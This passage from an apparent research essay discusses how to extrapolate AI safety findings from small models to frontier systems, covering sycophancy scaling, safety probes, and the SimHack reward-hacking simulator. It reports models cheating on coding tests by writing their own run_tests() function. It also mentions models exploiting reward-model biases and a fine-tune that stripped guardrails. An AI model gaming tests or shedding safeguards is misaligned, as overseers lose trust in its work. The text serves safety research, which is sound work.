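| The failure can occur | Cheating on coding tests | It recurred in all four open models, but in GPT-OSS only when the prompt described the loopholes. |
| | Exploiting reward-model biases | It recurred in Llama 70B after training designed to produce it. |
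| Direction under training | Good examples in documents improve behaviour | The direction held on the original questions and disappeared on realistic tasks. |
| | Consistency training reduces sycophancy | The direction held from Gemma 2B to Gemini 2.5 Flash. |
| Rate | How often models choose misaligned actions | The rates differed greatly, sometimes between two runs of one model. |
| Shape of a curve | Nothing comparable | There is no evidence either way. |
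| Mechanism | A strong model's own preferences can correct a weak teacher's labels | On Sonnet 4 those preferences were too faint, at least as Anthropic measured them. |
| Ranking of remedies | DPO against consistency training for sycophancy | DPO went from very effective on the smallest model to worst on Gemini. |

The empty row is unfortunate because the overoptimization curves are the most precise results that small models have produced. The row on mechanism is more useful than it looks because the failure Wen and colleagues reported had a measurable cause, so another group could check how strong a model's preferences are before trying the method. No one has found a similar cause for DPO's fall from very effective to worst, and until someone does, nobody can say which other remedies are at risk.

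### What gets tried and what gets published

This table can't be used to calculate a success rate because the cases aren't a representative sample. Only a company can test an idea in its production pipeline, and it chooses which ideas to test. Anthropic's fellowship programme, which produced both the weak-to-strong study and the search for remedies, uses open-weight models for all its projects, so a trial on Claude is an extra step. The ideas that get that far are presumably the promising ones, so an average finding from a small model might do worse in production.

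Picking the method with the highest score also makes a lower score on the next model more likely. Suppose a search tries 150 equally good methods, and the random error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best-scoring method will appear about 8 points better than it really is, and will lose that advantage on the next model even if nothing about the method depends on model size. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human researchers, whose ideas each had a single attempt. Some of what looks like a failure to transfer may come from choosing a method whose first score was high by chance.

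Publication also distorts the evidence, and not always in the same direction. A company has little commercial reason to announce that a failure found in a 7B model also occurs in its product, and more reason to announce a remedy that works. Yet OpenAI did publish its negative result, and Anthropic reported the trial on Sonnet 4, though only in a short passage of an otherwise positive account. Both companies also stopped early, OpenAI after trying one set of documents at one point in training, and Anthropic after trying one idea with one way of questioning the model. A company can reasonably drop an idea after a quick trial, but readers may take the result as conclusive.

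Outsiders who fail to reproduce a company's finding may blame missing details of the method and never write up the failure. Golechha and colleagues published a mixed result along with their code, so anyone can see how much their runs differed. Outsiders have no second run to examine for most of the company results here.

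## Designing a small-model study that can be extrapolated

Several past attempts to transfer findings changed the model's size, data, training stages and tests at once, so nobody could tell which change made a result disappear. Researchers who plan for extrapolation from the start can avoid much of this problem, even without access to a company's training pipeline.

### The procedure, step by step

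1. Decide what kind of claim the study will make, and what result would refute it. Researchers who choose the claim afterwards can pick whichever one the data happened to favour.
2. Train several sizes from base checkpoints with one recipe. Canale recommends at least five sizes that span a factor of 100. Starting from base checkpoints keeps most of the developer's own post-training out of the result. A 32B run takes about 32 times the compute of a 1B run on the same data, so the largest size uses most of the budget. Canale ran three seeds at most sizes but initially only one at 72B.
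3. Repeat the series in a second model family, because the trend may reverse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models when a performance target gave them a reason to break rules. In one family the larger model behaved worse, and in another it behaved better.
4. Change one recipe item at a time, such as the preference data or the KL penalty, so that any difference has one possible cause. Make each change at two sizes, since its effect may depend on size. Three changes at two sizes with three seeds take 18 runs, against 45 for a five-size series of each.
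5. Measure task ability beside the failure. Canale excluded sizes that failed a competence test, and counted a fault as corrected only if the model's general knowledge score stayed within 2 points of where it started. For sycophancy, the model also had to answer "(A)" between 30% and 70% of the time. Otherwise a model that always answered "(A)" could have passed as one that ignored the user's opinion.
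6. Hold out the largest size, and publish a prediction for it before running the test. A curve that fits points the researchers have already seen may fail on the next one.
7. Run the same test on frontier systems through their public interfaces, and record the version, date and reasoning setting. Predict a pattern as well as a rate, such as which subjects produce the most caving, because a single rate can match by luck.

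The judge can also distort the trend. A fixed judge may miss more failures as models get stronger, which makes large models look better than they are. Canale suggests planting known failures at every model size and checking what share the judge finds.

Even a careful study across model sizes may be inconclusive. In Canale's study of Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed to correct sycophancy grew roughly as model size to the power 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether compute grows more slowly than model size.

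### Predicting the next size in advance

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) shows how well step 6 can work for monitoring. A safety probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to detect, for example, that an assistant is agreeing with a false claim. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families and measured their error on a scale where 0 is a perfect probe and 0.5 is guessing.

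One study fitted a curve to at least the three smallest models in a family and recorded a prediction for the next size before measuring it. The prediction was within 0.02 of the actual error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in only 54% of cases. Fitting the curve to more sizes improved the predictions. For Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 with three sizes, and 10 of 12 with six.

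The slopes differed between families. Doubling the model's size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral 3. If those rates held for five doublings, the error would fall by about 75% in one family and 30% in the other. A group that studied only one family and applied its slope to the other would get the wrong forecast.

Wu and Wei predicted results only for the next model size up within a family, and they used base models that had not been through RLHF. They also measured how easily a probe can detect a behaviour, which may change more regularly with model size than how often a trained model shows that behaviour.

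### A forecast for 70B

Suppose a team runs RLHF on models of four sizes with the same recipe and measures how often each model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user.

| Size | Caving rate | log₁₀ of size in billions | Logit of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 46% | 0 | −0.16 |
| 3B | 37% | 0.48 | −0.53 |
| 8B | 35% | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| 32B | 26% | 1.51 | −1.05 |

The logit of a rate $p$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. A straight line through the logits always converts back to rates between 0% and 100%, while one through the rates would eventually go below 0%.

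The team first fits a line to the rates at the three smaller sizes and predicts 27% for the 32B model. The actual rate is 26%, but this match is weak evidence that the method works, because the 95% prediction interval runs from about 3% to 85% and would have included almost any result. The interval is so wide because three points give a poor estimate of how much the rates scatter around the line.

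With all four sizes, the fitted line is

$$\text{logit}(p) = -0.19 - 0.56\,\log_{10} N$$

where $N$ is the size in billions of parameters. At 70B the logit is −1.22, or a caving rate of 23%. The prediction interval in logits is

$$-1.22 \;\pm\; t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m} + \frac{(x_* - \bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}}$$

Here $m = 4$ is the number of sizes, $s = 0.079$ is the typical distance of a point from the line, and the multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for four points. $S_{xx} = 1.23$ measures the spread of the sizes. The last term grows as the target $x_* = 1.85$ moves away from the average log size $\bar x = 0.72$. The interval is −1.22 ± 0.51, or 15% to 33%. A fifth size at 14B with the same scatter would narrow it to about 17% to 30%, mainly because $t$ would drop to 3.18.

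This interval assumes that the line stays straight up to 70B and that the recipe stays the same. To test the second assumption, the team retrains the 8B model on comparisons from users rating answers to their own questions, instead of from paid annotators. The caving rate rises from 35% to 62%, an increase of 1.11 in logits. Going from 8B to 70B lowers the logit by only 0.53, so changing the data has about twice the effect of changing the size, and in the opposite direction.

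If the shift is the same at 70B, the forecast becomes 47%, far outside the original interval and about the same as the 1B model's result with the old data. Someone who doesn't know which kind of comparisons a company uses should report both 23% and 47%. Testing more model sizes would narrow the interval around each number but wouldn't help choose between them.

### When the parameter count is unknown

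A trend line fitted against the logarithm of model size can't be extrapolated to a system whose size is secret. Even a public size can be ambiguous, because some models use only part of their network for each token. One Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, and either number could be used as its size.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced size with measured capability. Their method has two main equations:

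$$\text{logit}(E_m) \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha \qquad\qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$E_m$ is the error rate of model $m$ on the task to be predicted, $S_m$ is a short list of capability scores, and $C_m$ is training compute. The second equation has separate constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ for each family $f$, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Since the first equation uses the same constants for every family, researchers can forecast the error rate of a company's model from $S_m$ alone, which they can calculate from public benchmark scores.

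Ruan and colleagues derived these scores from standard benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families. They looked for the weighted combinations of benchmark results that best explained the differences between models. One combination, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97%.

They then fitted the first equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and used it to predict the results of 30 larger ones. Capability scores gave much better predictions than compute or parameter count, even on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts on those tasks held up well. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from weaker models, though this test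 held out only the best tenth of the models on each benchmark.

The method takes little compute because it requires no training. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, and one of the published shortlists has eight models, all with at most 7 billion parameters. Those models are now old, but choosing families that differ widely in ability still makes sense.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these laws as more accurate than ones based on compute or parameter count. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) used public capability scores to predict which AI systems would improve sooner over repeated rounds of physical tasks. It ordered every pair correctly, but covered only six systems.

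To predict how often a frontier system will show a safety failure, a group would test 10 to 20 open models for it, fit the logit of the failure rate to their capability scores, and apply the fit to the frontier system's score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, is one existing source of scores. In its table from spring 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, so a forecast for GPT-5.5 has to extend only about 7 points beyond the open models. But GPT-5.5's confidence interval, 155.4 to 165.8, is wider than that gap.

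The bigger weakness is that the first equation leaves out the training recipe. Ruan and colleagues predicted abilities, which depend mainly on pretraining. Sycophancy and reward hacking depend much more on post-training, so equally capable models may have very different rates. This makes the forecast less accurate, but it can also help estimate the effect of a company's training. If the forecast is that open models of a certain ability would cave to users 25% of the time, and a company's equally capable product caves 8% of the time, the difference is a rough estimate of how much the company's training reduced caving.

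### SimHack

Researchers can also forecast the course of a training run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicted the onset of reward hacking during reinforcement learning on coding problems. Onset was the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. In the main experiment, the prompt mentioned a function called `run_tests()` without showing it, so a model could earn full reward by writing its own easy version.

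Their simulator represents the model by three probabilities for each training problem, rather than by its weights. These are the probabilities that the model solves the problem, hacks the tests, or does something else. At each step, the simulator draws a batch of answers, then adjusts the probabilities according to which answers earned more reward. A rewarded hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on others. The researchers estimated the size of these effects from real training runs.

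They fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B that all used the same recipe, then used it to forecast the results of eight recipes for Qwen3-4B. The recipes varied in learning rate, the order of the problems, and the number of answers sampled per problem. They then ran each recipe ten times.

| Forecast based on | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
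| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The SimHack simulator predicted the held-out runs better than five real runs of the same recipe did, which partly reflects how much repeated runs vary. Both forecasts had exactly zero error on the recipe with the lower learning rate, probably because hacking never reached 50% and the researchers counted the last training step as the onset. This makes both forecasts look more accurate than they are. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

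The results also help explain why small studies disagree about hacking. A model that hacked more before training did not always reach the onset of hacking sooner. Sampling more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, and putting easy problems first made it earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders that it predicted would be safer. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones.

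This is good evidence for extrapolating from 0.6B to 4B, but no model in the study was larger. Both models were Qwen3, with reasoning switched off, and the researchers knew the loopholes in advance. The simulator also needs the same pool of problems and many answers from the larger model before that model's training starts. In the main experiment, that meant 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers in total. A company could do this with its own checkpoints, but outsiders could not.

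The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one 4B run took about 49, so the simulator starts to save compute after about three recipes, not counting the compute for the million initial answers.

### Scoring whether remedies keep their rank

To compare rankings at two sizes, researchers can take every pair of remedies and check whether the same one wins at both. Kendall's $\tau$ turns this into a score:

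$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The rank correlation $\tau$ is 1 if the order of the remedies is the same and −1 if it is reversed. With three remedies, a random order matches perfectly one time in six, so even $\tau = 1$ is weak evidence. With five remedies, the chance is one in 120.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides data to try this on. Li trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models on school mathematics problems with several methods, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and two DPO variants called KTO and SimPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

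| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

All six pairs of methods rank in the same order at 1.5B and 3B ($\tau = 1$), but all six reverse between 3B and 7B ($\tau = -1$). A team that checked its ranking only at the two smaller sizes would have trusted it and chosen the worst of the four methods for the 7B model.

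Li attributes the reversal to size, but much of it seems to come from how the models formatted their answers. The scores count only answers in the required format. With more lenient marking, SimPO's score at 7B drops by 4.9 points and supervised fine-tuning's rises by 3.9, which shrinks the gap from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Li also trained only a small adapter at 7B but all the weights in the smaller models, though the two approaches differed little when compared at 3B.

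Noise can also change the ranking of remedies. Li found a software bug that had made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs. After the fix, DPO's score at 3B had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, more than twice the gap between DPO and KTO. Researchers should therefore recalculate $\tau$ many times with resampled seeds and test questions, and report the range.

A second score, the loss from using the small model's best remedy on the large model, shows whether a changed ranking matters. In Li's table, this loss is 9.4 points. If the remedies work about equally well, $\tau$ may be low even though the loss is close to zero. Wu and Wei used a similar measure when they predicted which of two kinds of probe would work better on a larger model. Their wrong picks increased the error by only 0.006 on average.

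Fitting a separate curve for each kind of probe can predict when a different kind will become the better one. For Qwen2.5-32B, curves from smaller models predicted this change at 9,300 training labels, and the measured point was 9,100. Researchers could do the same for remedies by fitting each one's failure rate against model size, instead of assuming that their order stays the same.

### Tests between a small model and a frontier system

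The most capable open models are much closer to the frontier than the ones most academics train. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it had estimated three months. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

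Open-weight models above 100B are therefore a useful intermediate test for failures that depend on ability, but they are expensive to use. The weights of a 235B model take up about 470 gigabytes at the usual precision, which nearly fills six 80-gigabyte GPUs, and running the model takes more memory. Training all the weights in the ordinary way takes about eight times as much memory as storing them, although training a small adapter takes far less. Researchers who use a hosting service don't need their own hardware, but some services may run a compressed copy that behaves slightly differently. A large open model's training recipe may also differ from a frontier company's.

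Some companies let customers fine-tune their models online for a fee, without needing their own hardware. Canale cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety guardrails. A group could use such a service to test whether its fact-checked answers reduce caving in a larger model. But the training starts from the finished product, so the group can't learn what the company's original RLHF did. The company also controls which methods and data it allows, and may withdraw the model before anyone repeats the experiment.

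A laboratory or public institute can run the most informative tests. Institutes can afford larger training runs, though they may have no more access to a company's weights than a university does. A 70B version of one of Deng and colleagues' 4B runs would take about 860 GPU-hours, or 8,600 for ten seeds, if GPU time grows in proportion to model size.

A company can help much more cheaply because it already has the checkpoints. An outside group could supply 1,000 questions and a fixed scoring program, and ask the company to run them on the checkpoints from just before and just after RLHF. The company would have to publish only two rates, not its weights, data or model size. The company could still refuse, or agree only when it expects a good result, so the group should publish its questions and prediction before asking.
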